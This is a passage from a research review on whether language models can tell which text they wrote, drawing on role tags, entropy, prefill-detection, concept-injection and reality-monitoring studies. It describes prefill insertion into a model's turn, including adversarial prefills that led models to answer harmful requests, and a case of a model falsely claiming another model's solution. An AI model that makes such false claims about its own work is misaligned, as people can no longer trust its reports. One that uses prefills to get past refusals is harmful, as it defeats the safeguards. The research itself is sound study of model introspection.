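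A full design could use three tags (user, assistant and tool), three matching styles, two topics and two authors, which makes 36 conditions. The topics could be the reader's holiday plans, which a user might raise, and the history of a railway station, which is more typical of a web page. The model under test would write half of the texts and people would write the other half, both in all three styles. Each text would appear under every tag, with the same length, position and surrounding messages. The templates should add no formatting beyond the role tag, because extra formatting, such as an empty reasoning block, can also act as a cue.

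The researchers should measure source attribution both explicitly and implicitly. For the explicit measure, they could ask which role a message was in and, separately, who composed it. The correct answers differ when a developer has written an assistant turn. The implicit measures should not mention source, because a direct question may itself make the model look for the tag, much as Lindsay and Johnson's source test made people consider where a memory came from. The researchers could use role probes, or they could add a harmless request to each text, such as ending the reply with a certain word, and see when the model complies. Li and colleagues' number-guessing game would work for the user and assistant tags.

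Varying the strength of each style in steps would also help. On the additive model, the attributed role should change at the style strength where the content term equals the tag term, which would show how strong a style must be to override the tag. If the tag's effect shrinks as the style gets stronger, the two effects are not simply additive.

If the model names the right role when asked but decides whether to comply with a request based on the request's style, it has the information about the role but doesn't use it for that decision. If style determines both the role it names and whether it complies, the information from the tag is probably too weak by the time the model answers. If who wrote the text still makes a difference after the researchers have matched tag, style and topic, the model must be recognising its own text by some other property.

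## Recognising one's own text without a tag

Role tags cannot prove who wrote a text, because users can paste a model's replies into their own messages and developers can write assistant turns. A model would need evidence other than the tag to tell whether it had written "Please delete the old draft".

### Surprisal and entropy

One possible cue is that a model finds its own text easy to predict. The surprisal of a token is S = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token just before reading it. Entropy is the average surprisal the model expects from the next token:

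H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum covers every token that could come next. With natural logarithms, the unit of both is the nat.

Surprisal measures how unexpected a token was, and entropy measures how uncertain the model was before seeing it. If a model has read "Please delete the old" and gives "draft" a probability of 0.5 and "file" and "version" 0.25 each, the surprisal is 0.69 nats for "draft" and 1.39 for each of the other two. The entropy is the average of these surprisals weighted by probability, 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 1.39, or 1.04 nats. If the model instead gave "draft" 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy would be 0.11 nats.

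In the simplest setting, software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The average surprisal of the model's own text then equals the entropy of those probabilities, which is 1.04 nats in this example. A writer who chose "version" 60% of the time and the other words 20% each would produce text with an average surprisal of 1.25 nats. This lower surprisal is why a model's own text tends to be fluent to it.

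Low surprisal doesn't prove authorship, though. Text from a writer who always chose "draft" would have an average surprisal of 0.69, lower than that of the model's own text. Famous passages are an extreme case, because a model trained on many copies of them can predict them almost word for word.

### Five models reading each other's answers

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of recognition without asking models about authorship. They had five chat models (Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B) answer the same 20 questions, such as what causes earthquakes. They then gave Llama all the answers in three formats, as an assistant turn, as a user turn, and with no chat formatting, and measured the average entropy of Llama's next-token predictions as it read.

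Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was widest in the assistant turn. The assistant format also lowered entropy by itself, so the tag and the text both had an effect. The base version of this chat model had nearly the same entropy on these answers whoever had written them.

Llama's answers might simply have been more predictable than the others for any reader. To check this, the researchers had each of the five models read every model's answers in the assistant format. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model's answers had been the most predictable for every reader, only that model could have had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If each reader's lowest entropy had fallen on a random author, the probability of all five matching would have been (1/5)<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 3,125.

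The pattern also held when the researchers told all five models to write and read as a pirate, and again as a scientist. So the models did not need the usual assistant voice to respond differently to their own text. That voice still helped Llama, whose entropy was lower when it wrote and read as the same character than as different ones, and lowest when that character was the default assistant.

G. and Lindsey also report a much larger gap between Llama's own chats (a median entropy of 0.02 nats) and ordinary web text (1.74 nats). But web text differs from those chats in format, topic and quality as well as authorship. The fairer comparison is between models answering the same questions, where the gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with around 70 billion parameters.

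### How the effect depends on size and training

Models with about 2 billion parameters showed essentially no difference between their own answers and other models' answers. The difference grew with each increase in size, to 8, 30 and then 70 billion parameters. Each size class contained only two or three models.

To see when the effect appears in training, G. and Lindsey used OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers released versions from several stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to predict example replies. Preference training then teaches it to favour the better of two replies. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

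| Stage | Entropy on its own text, compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Base model | essentially no difference |
| After supervised fine-tuning | lower in the assistant turn, higher in the other two formats |
| After preference training | lower in all three formats |
| After reinforcement learning | lower in all three formats, by a wider margin |

After supervised fine-tuning, the effect depended on the assistant tag. Preference training removed this dependence, so the model responded differently to its own text even in a user turn. This is a reason not to treat tags and content cues as entirely separate, since a tag can determine whether a content cue has any effect.

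Supervised fine-tuning and preference training both use replies that the model didn't generate during that training. So a model can become sensitive to its own text without practising on its own output. This may be because training on one kind of reply makes the model confident about that kind, and it then writes similar replies itself. However, the researchers tested each version of the model on text that version wrote. Preference training may have changed the model's writing as well as its reading, for instance by making its replies more uniform, and the results do not separate these effects.

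### From predictable input to confident output

Part of the explanation is that when a model reads text it expected, it becomes more confident about what comes next. G. and Lindsey tested this by keeping the text the same and adding one token, which they chose from different places in the model's ranking of likely continuations. If H is the entropy before the added token, H′ the entropy after it and S the token's surprisal, the results roughly followed a straight line:

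(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β.

Entropy tended to rise after a token that was more surprising than expected and fall after one that was less surprising. The strength of this effect, a, was similar for the chat model in a chat, the chat model reading web pages, and the base model reading web pages. But β, the change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected, was strongly negative only in chats.

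The researchers also found a pattern in Llama's activations that tracks how surprising the latest token was. Steering towards "more surprising" raised the entropy of Llama's predictions, and steering the other way lowered it. The model also represents its own entropy, but steering along that representation had almost no effect.

G. and Lindsey call the lower entropy implicit recognition. Their results show that models respond differently to their own text, but fluency could produce this response even if the model doesn't represent who wrote the text. People can also find a word easy to read without knowing why, as Jacoby and Whitehouse's participants did. G. and Lindsey leave open how a model determines that it is reading its own text, but suggest that style and the default assistant's character may both contribute.

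### Asking models which text is theirs

Researchers have also asked models directly whether they wrote a text, and Jack Lindsey summarises the early results in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Panickssery and colleagues found that models could to some extent tell their own output from that of people and other models, and that the models that were better at this also tended to prefer their own answers. Davidson and colleagues, using different prompts, found no consistent self-recognition, and their models instead chose whichever answer seemed best. Laine and colleagues got mixed results, with some models clearly above chance.

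Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tried to explain such successes. They distinguished knowing one's own writing style from merely telling two sets of texts apart. In one test, Llama saw two texts, one its own and one by a person or another model, and had to pick its own. It did surprisingly well at first, but it was relying on length, because its texts were often longer than the alternatives. After the researchers trimmed the texts to equal length, it could still tell its own from people's, but mostly not from those of other chat models.

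This suggests the model was recognising how chat models write in general. It was also less accurate when it saw only one text at a time. On four collections of texts, it told its own writing from people's with 57%, 61%, 52% and 66% accuracy, though 52% is too close to chance to count as recognition. The base model stayed near 50% on all four.

Surprisal hardly explained Llama's answers. Perplexity, which is based on a text's average surprisal, had a correlation of at most 0.16 with them, usually in the wrong direction. In most comparisons, the model would have done better by claiming the more predictable text. Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction in the activations that controlled the answers. By adding or subtracting it, they could make Llama claim or deny almost any text. They had derived the direction from cases where the model answered correctly, so it could reflect whatever cue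 the model had used in those cases, but it doesn't identify that cue.

*Know Thyself?* (2025) found that ten newer models were even worse at recognising their own text. If each of ten models writes a tenth of the texts, a model that always denies authorship is right 90% of the time. Most of the ten scored lower than that, though they rarely claimed a text as their own. When they had to name which of the ten had written a text, their accuracy was close to chance.

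By November 2026, models were far better at a related task. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, showed models stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies, without a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon both named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight companies, accuracy was at most 35%. Naming a company is easier than naming an exact model, so this result does not contradict *Know Thyself?*

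Claude Opus 5.5 can recognise Claude's writing, but it can also recognise writing by GPT and Gemini. It named the writers of 92% of stories by human authors it said it knew well, compared with less than 2% of texts by authors it said it didn't know at all. A model other than Claude could in principle recognise Claude's writing in the same way if it had read a lot of it.

The mistakes that Desai and colleagues found also suggest this. Texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, were similar enough to Claude's that the models usually attributed them to Claude. The researchers suspect that some companies train their models on the output of others, which would explain the similarity.

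*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) examined models' activations instead of their answers, using summaries of 8,192 news articles. A linear classifier could separate models' own summaries from people's, even when the summaries were very short, and it worked about equally well at every layer after the first. Because the distinction is available so early, it probably comes largely from the text's style. The other summaries were by people, so the classifier could again be detecting the difference between human and machine writing.

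### The same model as a librarian and a pirate

A better way to separate style from authorship is to change the style but not the author. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), Llama-3.1-70B wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles as 22 different characters. The model then judged, as the default assistant, whether it had written each summary.

| Text | Did the model produce it? | Probability of claiming it |
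|---|---|---|
| its ordinary summaries | yes | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| its summaries as a librarian | yes | 0.89 |
| its summaries as a pirate | yes | 0.05 |
| a base model's summaries | no | similar to its ordinary summaries |
| people's summaries | no | near 0 |
| famous texts, such as Shakespeare | no | near 0 |

Whether the model claimed to have written a text depended on how much the text sounded like the default assistant. If the model had answered according to authorship, it would have claimed the pirate's summaries and denied the base model's. The farther a character was from the assistant in the model's activations, the less often the model claimed that character's text (correlation −0.88). Its confidence that it had written its own summaries also fell sharply when their words had been sampled with very high randomness.

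Fluency alone does not explain this either, because the model found the famous texts very easy to predict and still denied writing them. It may have recognised them as Shakespeare's, or as the Declaration of Independence. G. found that a comparison of fluency works better for some characters. When the model judged as a pirate or a dragon, its claims were best predicted by

H<sub>assistant</sub>(text) − H<sub>character</sub>(text),

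which is how much lower its entropy was when it read the text as that character than when it read it as the default assistant. A famous text is easy for both, so the difference is small. But the formula always gives zero when the default assistant is the judge, so it can't explain why the assistant denies writing Shakespeare. All of this is also correlational evidence from one model, with about 30 summaries per condition.

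### Noticing an inserted reply

A prefill presents the reverse problem, because someone else wrote the text but it is tagged as the model's, and only the content can suggest otherwise. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice prefills. A model might object to a harmful prefill because of the harm, so they used harmless choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters. They wrote 1,527 questions, each with seven phrasings, and for each model kept those where it chose the same option all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

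The researchers then inserted text arguing for the other option in one of three places: a passage of reasoning, the opening of the answer, or a complete earlier reply. After the model had continued, they asked it whether all of its earlier text was its own, and it had to answer immediately. Opus 4.5 noticed between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where the text was inserted, and never denied writing its text in an unaltered conversation. At a 35% detection rate with no false alarms, the average of the accuracies on altered and unaltered conversations is (35 + 100) / 2 = 67.5%, compared with 50% for a model that always claims the text as its own. Four of the eight models in the study hardly ever noticed an insertion.

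For this measurement, Opus 4.5 had written the inserted passages in a separate exchange, on instructions to argue for a given option. When it correctly answered "not me", it was probably responding to how its writing under those instructions differed from its usual replies, since no other model had written the words.

Wang and colleagues also recorded whether the model went back to its usual preference. This turned out to be a largely separate behaviour with a different cause. They had other models reword the passages without changing the argument, and they compared passages for and against the model's usual choice. For Opus 4.5, each change multiplied the odds as follows:

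| Change to the inserted text | Odds of noticing it | Odds of reverting to the usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| another model rewords it | × 4.73 | × 1.60 |
| it argues against the model's preference | × 1.74 | × 32.4 |

If the model otherwise noticed 10% of insertions, rewording would raise that to about 34%, and an unwelcome argument would raise it to about 16%. The effect of rewording on reverting is doubtful, since it almost disappeared in an analysis that allowed for differences between questions. The two other Claude models also noticed insertions mainly by their style. Rewording made no detectable difference to how often Gemini 3 Flash noticed insertions, but the model noticed them more often when they argued against its preference.

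A model can therefore change its answer without noticing that the earlier text wasn't its own. On more serious questions about ethics and AI behaviour, Opus 4.5 usually rejected the inserted position but almost never disowned the text. In one case, it treated the inserted words as its own mistake, explaining that its first response had been "overthinking it".

### Other cues that pass for self-recognition

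When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, it noticed far more insertions. For inserted reasoning, 97% of its explanations cited an odd structure, mostly a visible tag marking the text as reasoning. The researchers had added this tag because they could not write into the model's hidden reasoning, and Opus rarely produces such a tag for a casual question. For inserted openings, it usually said the voice did not sound right.

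Longer transcripts contained more misleading cues. On a set of programming tasks, Gemini models and GPT-5.2 claimed successful work as their own more often than failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a solution by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and falsely added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Success is a poor cue to authorship when every model in the comparison sometimes succeeds, and the claim may have been more about taking credit than recognising a source.

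In another case, the testing software stored an identifier with each message from GPT-5.2 and appended it to the text when sending the conversation to another model. The model could see the identifier, but people looking at the transcript could not. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited it as the reason for disowning a message. Leaving these hidden tags in raised Opus 4.5's attribution rate from 10% to 34% on ordinary chats but lowered it from 51% to 43% on the programming tasks.

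Wang and colleagues then gave 14 models the same conversations, with one assistant turn sometimes replaced. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, rating a random replaced turn as more suspicious than a random original one about 80% of the time. But the conversations came from existing collections, so the model hadn't written the original turns either and was picking out turns that didn't match the rest of the conversation. When the researchers only asked models to continue the conversations, fewer than 1% of the replies mentioned tampering.

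### What a well-matched imitation would show

Bayes' rule gives the best that any reader could do from the text alone. If a text x has probability p<sub>self</sub>(x) under the model and p<sub>other</sub>(x) under an imitator, then

odds that the model wrote x = prior odds × p<sub>self</sub>(x) / p<sub>other</sub>(x).

Small differences add up over many tokens. If the natural logarithm of this likelihood ratio averages 0.05 per token, it reaches 10 after 200 tokens, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. An ideal reader should therefore do better on longer texts, unless the imitation is perfect, in which case the ratio is 1 and more text doesn't help. In *Know Thyself?*, accuracy fell as texts got longer, so those models can't have been making good use of such differences.

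Wang and colleagues came close to this condition by giving the writer of the insertions five of the tested model's ordinary replies to imitate. Opus 4.5 then noticed 6% of the inserted reasoning, down from 34%, and none of the inserted openings or earlier replies, down from 35% and 9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 89% to 4% on reasoning. Both models had to answer immediately and might have noticed more if they could have reasoned first. But if they had succeeded earlier by knowing what they had written, imitating their style should not have made this much difference.

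This and the pirate's summaries make it more likely that models detect text that sounds like them than that they know what they wrote. Training makes them especially familiar with their own way of writing, as the entropy results show, and in ordinary use this familiarity is often a good guide to authorship. It fails when the model has written in an unusual voice or someone else has matched its usual one.

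Software outside the model picks each token and adds it to the context, and the model then processes it like a token from any other source. If a developer inserts exactly the reply that the model would have produced, with the same tags, the model computes the same activations as if it had produced the reply itself, so it cannot detect the insertion. A model could detect a well-written insertion only if the words differed from the reply it was going to produce and its activations still held some trace of that reply.

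## Whether a model can consult what it meant to say

Besides tags and style, a model might have another kind of evidence of authorship, a trace of what it was about to say. Suppose a developer inserts "Please delete the old draft" where the model was going to write something else. The inserted words don't change the activations the model had already computed for the earlier tokens.

### How a prediction can outlast the word that replaced it

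A model's activations at each token include its prediction of the next one. To save work, the software keeps a cache of what attention needs from each earlier token. This consists of a "value", which is the information the token passes on, and a "key", which helps determine how much weight the token gets. The weight that token t gives to token s is proportional to

exp(q<sub>t</sub> · k<sub>s</sub> / √d),

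where q<sub>t</sub> is a "query" computed at the later token, k<sub>s</sub> is the key of the earlier one, and d is the number of entries in each. A model could learn keys that represent the word it expects and queries that represent the word that actually came. The weight would then be high when the two match.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) provides evidence that changes to earlier activations can affect later answers. The researchers planted a concept in Qwen-32B only while the model computed the cache for the first turn of a conversation, yet they still found a signal of the concept in the probabilities of the model's later output.

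Such a trace is limited because a layer can read only what earlier layers computed for previous tokens, which excludes any prediction that forms in the last layer. The trace also contains probabilities rather than a chosen word, so it can show that a word was unlikely but not who supplied a likely one.

### Planting a reason for an out-of-place word

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic looked for such a trace in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He showed Claude models a line such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and asked what word they thought about when they read it. He then prefilled a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. In the next turn he asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically said it was an accident.

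Lindsey then added the concept of bread to the model's earlier activations without changing the text of the conversation. To find a direction for the concept, he recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He added this direction to the activations of the line about the clock, which came before the prefilled word. Claude Opus 4.1 then disowned the word significantly less often, provided he added the direction in the right range of layers, slightly past the middle of the model. When it accepted the word, it also made up a reason for having thought of it.

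He repeated this with 50 pairs of lines and words, and another Claude model judged whether each answer disowned the word. As a control, he planted a random other concept to check that the effect depended on the match with the prefilled word. He also planted the matching concept after the prefill, in the question about whether the word was an accident. This had no similar effect, so it wasn't enough for the concept to be active when the model answered.

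Lindsey found the largest effects in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and smaller ones in many of the other Claude models. The smaller effects are weak evidence because he took each model's largest reduction across all layers and strengths, and the largest of many noisy results can be above zero even if planting the concept does nothing. With 50 trials, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

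### Settling on a topic before the first word

A model can keep a trace of what it meant to say only if it planned it. G. and Lindsey gave a chat model and its base model eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each. For every request, the chat model's answers covered fewer topics than the base model's, and more of them shared a single topic. The chat model's topic was therefore largely determined before it began to answer. This doesn't prove that its activations already contained the topic, since a model that selected the food only on reaching that word would give the same answers.

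They also paired each open request with a specific one, such as a request to describe haggis. They prefilled the opening of the model's own answer to the specific request ("Haggis is") after both requests. In all eight pairs, the rest of the chat model's answer had higher entropy after the open request, where the opening didn't fit the topic the model would normally choose. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because naming a food narrows an open question.

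Surprisal could explain the difference. "Haggis" is an unlikely word after a request to think of any food, and surprising tokens tend to raise entropy, so the model may have reacted to an improbable word without comparing it to a stored plan. Style cannot explain the difference, because the opening was identical in both cases.

### What an explicit report of prefilling depends on

To study explicit reports, G. and Lindsey told Llama-3.1-70B there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response. The model had to answer the request, analyse its answer for signs of prefilling and judge whether researchers had written its beginning. The researchers replaced the cached keys and values for the user's request with those from the paired request. They could make this swap as late as the start of the analysis, which left the answer and its activations unchanged.

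| Answer in the context | Cached request after the swap | Verdict before | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model's own, on a topic it chose | the specific request, such as the one about haggis | not prefilled | "prefilled" in all 8 pairs for at least one timing of the swap |
| begins with a prefill on the specific topic | the matching specific request | "prefilled", with a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 in 5 pairs | probability below 0.01 in 4 pairs and 0.16 in the fifth |

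In the first result, a swap at the first generated token worked in only five of the eight pairs, but the swaps did change verdicts in both directions.

They also cast doubt on the model's explanations. The instructions suggested looking for a change of style or an unfamiliar voice, and in one sample transcript the model justified its "prefilled" verdict by calling the first sentence more poetic than its usual tone. But the late swap could reverse a verdict without changing a word of the answer, so style can't account for the reversal, though it might still contribute to some verdicts.

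G. and Lindsey next asked whether these reports depend on the same surprisal signal that affects entropy. They split the change that the swap caused in attention output into a part along the directions that represent surprisal and entropy, and the remainder. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the remainder reproduced the full effect. Explicit reports therefore seem to use a different mechanism, which the model can apply after it has finished answering. This may be why perplexity hardly predicted Llama's claims of authorship in Ackerman and Panickssery's tests.

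However, the swap does not isolate a plan. The cached activations of a request to describe haggis contain the request as well as any intention to talk about haggis. After the swap, the cached request calls for an answer about haggis rather than pizza, so a model with no stored plan could reach the same verdicts by checking whether its answer fits the request.

Wang and colleagues measured how often behaviour and explicit reports disagreed. When they inserted a complete earlier reply, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without disowning the reply in 28% of cases, and disowned the reply without returning to its preference in 4%. When they inserted the opening of an answer, the figures were 12% and 28%. If the model regularly compared the inserted text with what it would have said, it should more often do both or neither.

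### Remembered effort and earlier predictions

People recognise their own words partly by remembering the mental effort of thinking of them. A model has no direct counterpart to this, because it processes inserted tokens just like its own. Its closest equivalent is the prediction it made just before the word.

A missing trace may work similarly in people and models. People who don't remember thinking of a word tend to attribute it to somebody else, and Claude disowned words that its earlier activations had not made likely. But remembered effort comes from producing a word, while a model can predict a word that someone else then supplies. In this respect the model's check is more like corollary discharge, which an outside source can also satisfy by matching the prediction.

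### The sceptical reading

Lindsey describes two ways a model could decide whether it meant to say "bread". It could recompute what it would have said, or it could consult the prediction it made at the time. He thinks the planting experiment supports the second, at least in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, though he allows for a spectrum between the two.

A sceptic can explain the result without a stored intention. Planting "bread" in the activations of a line about a clock makes the model represent the line as partly about bread, so "bread" fits as an answer when the model later processes the line again. Lindsey's control, in which he planted the concept after the prefill, doesn't exclude this explanation, because it left the line's activations unchanged. He also tested whether the model could still copy out the line, but a model could do that and still associate the words with bread.

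The simplest mechanism Lindsey proposes is itself a check of how likely the word was, given the model's earlier activations. He and a sceptic could therefore agree on much of what happens but still disagree about whether the model is consulting an intention.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on internal states beyond what the input alone provides, and it must come from a representation *about* another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". Lindsey's prefill experiment meets the first condition, because the text was the same with and without the planted concept, but it doesn't establish the second. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule that reports tampering whenever activations exceed a certain size could be accurate without monitoring the model's thoughts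 as such.

The second condition may not matter much for source attribution. Singh and colleagues distinguish it from source monitoring and note that a model could report sources correctly by simpler means. If a model compared a word with an earlier prediction, that would be a third kind of evidence, even if the model had no thought of the form "I intended that". If the model only judges afresh whether the word fits the text, it is using a content cue.

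### What later studies found

Singh and colleagues tested another of Lindsey's experiments, in which a model has to report whether a researcher has injected a "thought" into its activations. In Lindsey's experiment, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections too. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models couldn't reliably tell these prompts from injections, so they may have been reacting to anything unusual.

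Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reached a more favourable conclusion with Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. These models could often detect an injection but not identify it, and 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald count this as a kind of introspection that detects that something is odd but not what it is. They also prefilled an out-of-place word such as "Bread." where the model would normally have acknowledged the instructions. Without an injection, neither model then claimed to detect an injected thought, so an odd word in their own turn wasn't enough to cause a false report.

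According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald also considered whether a steered model detects an anomaly because ordinary text looks unusual to it. The sceptical reading of the prefill experiment is the reverse, that an unusual word looks ordinary to a model steered towards it.

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, asked ten open-weight models Lindsey's question about accidents. They used prefills that led the models to answer harmful requests, rather than planting concepts. When a prefill changed whether a model refused, the models still claimed to have meant the reply 25.3% of the time on average. When they denied meaning it, they often cited a policy or a safety failure. In six models, the researchers removed a direction in the activations that drives refusal, and the difference between prefilled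 and ordinary replies nearly vanished. Removing a random direction also reduced the difference in several models, so refusal may not be the only cause.

"I didn't mean to say that" can therefore express disapproval of the words, even if the model has no trace of a different plan. Disapproval can't explain Lindsey's result, because his random words were harmless. But when Nguyen and colleagues used harmless prefills, the Qwen models they tested claimed prefilled replies as their own about as often as ordinary ones, while two Gemma models still claimed the prefilled ones less often.

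The wording of the question also mattered. The larger Qwen models almost always answered no when asked whether anyone had tampered with their response, even when there had been a prefill. Training could improve answers to the question about intention, but this didn't carry over to the question about tampering. A model that consulted a record of what it was about to say should be able to use that record to answer both questions.

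### Separating a stored prediction from a fresh judgement

Researchers could separate the two explanations by editing activations at different positions in the context. Lindsey planted the concept in the line, which affects both what the line seems to be about and what the model predicts as its answer. Researchers could instead leave the line alone and plant "bread" only at the last token before the reply, where the model predicts the reply's first word. They could also plant "bread" in the line but restore the original activations at that last token.

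If the model consults its stored prediction, it should accept "bread" in the first condition and reject it in the second. If it instead rereads the line and judges whether the word fits, the results should be reversed. Finding no effect at the last token would not rule out a plan, because the model might store it at several tokens of the request.

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports a test of this kind on much simpler trained agents, which receive an echo of their own messages. The experimenters either forced an agent's message or corrupted its echo, and both interventions increased the agent's tendency to speak at the next step by the same amount (0.141). If the agent had compared the echo with the message it actually sent, only the corrupted echo would have produced a mismatch, so the equal reactions suggest that it compared the echo with the message it had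 intended to send. The agent did not react when the experimenters forced a message but withheld the echo, so it needed both the intention and the echo to detect a mismatch.

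## The case that source confusion in models is a memory failure

When people misremember who said something, psychologists call it a memory error even if the right information is still in memory. For example, asking participants about the source could have prevented the errors they made on Lindsay and Johnson's yes-or-no test.

By that standard, a model has a memory failure if it can't recover the source when it needs it, though the role tags may still be in its context. If this view is right, models will do worse, as people do, when they have more to keep track of and when more text separates the words from the question about their source. The view also covers cases where software has deleted the record, so that even a perfect reader could not recover the source.

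### Words supplied and words invented

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a psychological experiment for six open-weight models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. Each trial used a pair of words. In half of the trials, the user's message contained both words and the model had to copy the second. In the other half, the second word was blank and the model had to invent one. The model then had to label the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (invented).

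In the first experiment, the models judged each word almost at once, either in the same reply or a few turns later. All six models identified every word they had invented, but they varied more on the supplied words. When the task was spread over several turns, Llama 3.3 identified all of the supplied words and the smaller Gemma 3 only 48%. Gemma's perfect score on invented words is less impressive because it also called about half of the supplied words its own.

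Some of these errors began before the model judged the source. Models sometimes wrote a different word instead of copying the supplied one, and this was the strongest predictor of a wrong answer. The smaller Gemma 3 did this in 63% of trials when it had to do everything in one reply. If it then answered "internal", Ranjan and colleagues counted an error, even though the model had produced the word itself.

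Misreading doesn't explain all the source errors, though. When the task was spread over several turns, the same model miscopied only 10% of the supplied words, but it correctly identified the source of 54% of those it had copied properly. This is possibly because the copied word was now in an earlier assistant message, so a model that looked only at its own reply would take the word for its own.

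### Testing after the whole list

The second experiment was closer to a human memory test. The model went through 10 or 20 pairs, half with an invented word. Then, for every pair, it was given only the first word and had to identify where the second had come from. In some runs, the next message also included the correct source and whether the model's last answer was right. Ranjan and colleagues ran each combination of model, list length and feedback 200 times.

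Accuracy averaged 66% for supplied words and 48% for invented words, so the invented words, which had been easier, were now harder. The table shows the runs with and without feedback separately. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two because every list contained equal numbers of supplied and invented words.

| | Correct on supplied words | Correct on invented words | Correct overall | Answers of "external" |
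|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% | 68.9% |
| Feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% | 49.9% |

Without feedback, the models answered "external" more than two thirds of the time. They gave that answer for 76% of supplied words and 62% of words they had invented, so only the 14-point difference shows any ability to tell the two apart. Feedback removed the preference for "external" but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The models therefore improved on invented words by answering "internal" more often, and their accuracy on supplied words fell by about as much.

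Misreading explained little in this experiment. Without feedback, the models correctly identified 79% of the supplied words they had copied properly and 68% of those they had not. Feedback also made misreading more common, multiplying its odds by 3.7 for the shorter lists.

### A preference for "external"

A model can score well on supplied words by always answering "external". One version of the larger Gemma 3 came close to doing this. In 376 of its 400 runs without feedback, it called all its own words external, and in the other 24 it called them all internal.

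Ranjan and colleagues separated this kind of preference from real discrimination with a standard measure,

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of invented words that the model calls internal, F is the share of supplied words that it calls internal, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If a model calls both kinds of word internal equally often, d′ is zero, whatever its preference. A model with no preference and a d′ of 2 would be right about 84% of the time.

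Without feedback, d′ was close to zero for most of the models. Llama 3.3 was the clear exception, with 2.01 on the shorter lists and 1.62 on the longer ones. If one model is right about 80% of the time and five are guessing, the average is 55%, close to the 57% in the table. The rival explanation is therefore largely correct for most of these models. They did better on supplied words mainly because they tended to answer "external", so the averages are not evidence that models remember supplied words better.

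The best evidence for an effect of load comes from Llama 3.3, whose d′ fell when the list doubled, even though the researchers' correction for perfect scores raises the maximum possible d′ from about 2.8 on the shorter lists to 3.4 on the longer ones. Across all six models the effect was small. In the fitted statistical model, doubling the list without feedback lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 12% for invented words and 4% for supplied words, though the 4% drop could be due to chance. With feedback, doubling the list lowered the odds by about 27% and 20%.

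The effect of delay is harder to judge because the two experiments also asked different questions. In the first, the model could see the word, while in the second it saw only the first word of a pair and had to find the pair. Asking the second kind of question immediately after each pair would show how much of the drop was due to delay.

### What feedback did to individual models

Feedback raised Llama 3.3's d′ on the shorter lists to 2.28, but the model then tended to be more confident when it was wrong. The smaller Gemma 3 had a d′ of −0.95 with feedback, which is worse than chance.

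Feedback could have led to a negative d′ even if the model no longer had the source information. Random guessing would hardly be wrong so consistently, but each short list had five words of each kind, so once the feedback had mentioned one source more often, the other became more likely. A model that always chose the source mentioned more often so far would be right only about 35% of the time if the words came in random order. A d′ of −0.95 corresponds to about 32% correct for a model with no preference for either source, so Gemma could have produced most of its reversal without using the list.

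Accuracy feedback seems to help people. Ranjan and Odegaard (2024), in *Reality Monitoring, Fast and Slow*, found that it improved source identification for imagined items compared with feedback about speed, and made people's confidence in those judgements more informative. The contrast with the models is clearest for confidence, because better accuracy on imagined items alone could reflect a changed preference in people, as it did in the models.

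### What remained in the context at test

The study phase was still in the model's context when the test began. If a pair started with "table", the user's earlier message contained either "chair" or a blank. The model's reply contained the second word in both cases, so the role tags alone were not enough to answer the question. The model had to find the user's message about "table" and check whether the second word was missing, which a simple search program could have done without error.

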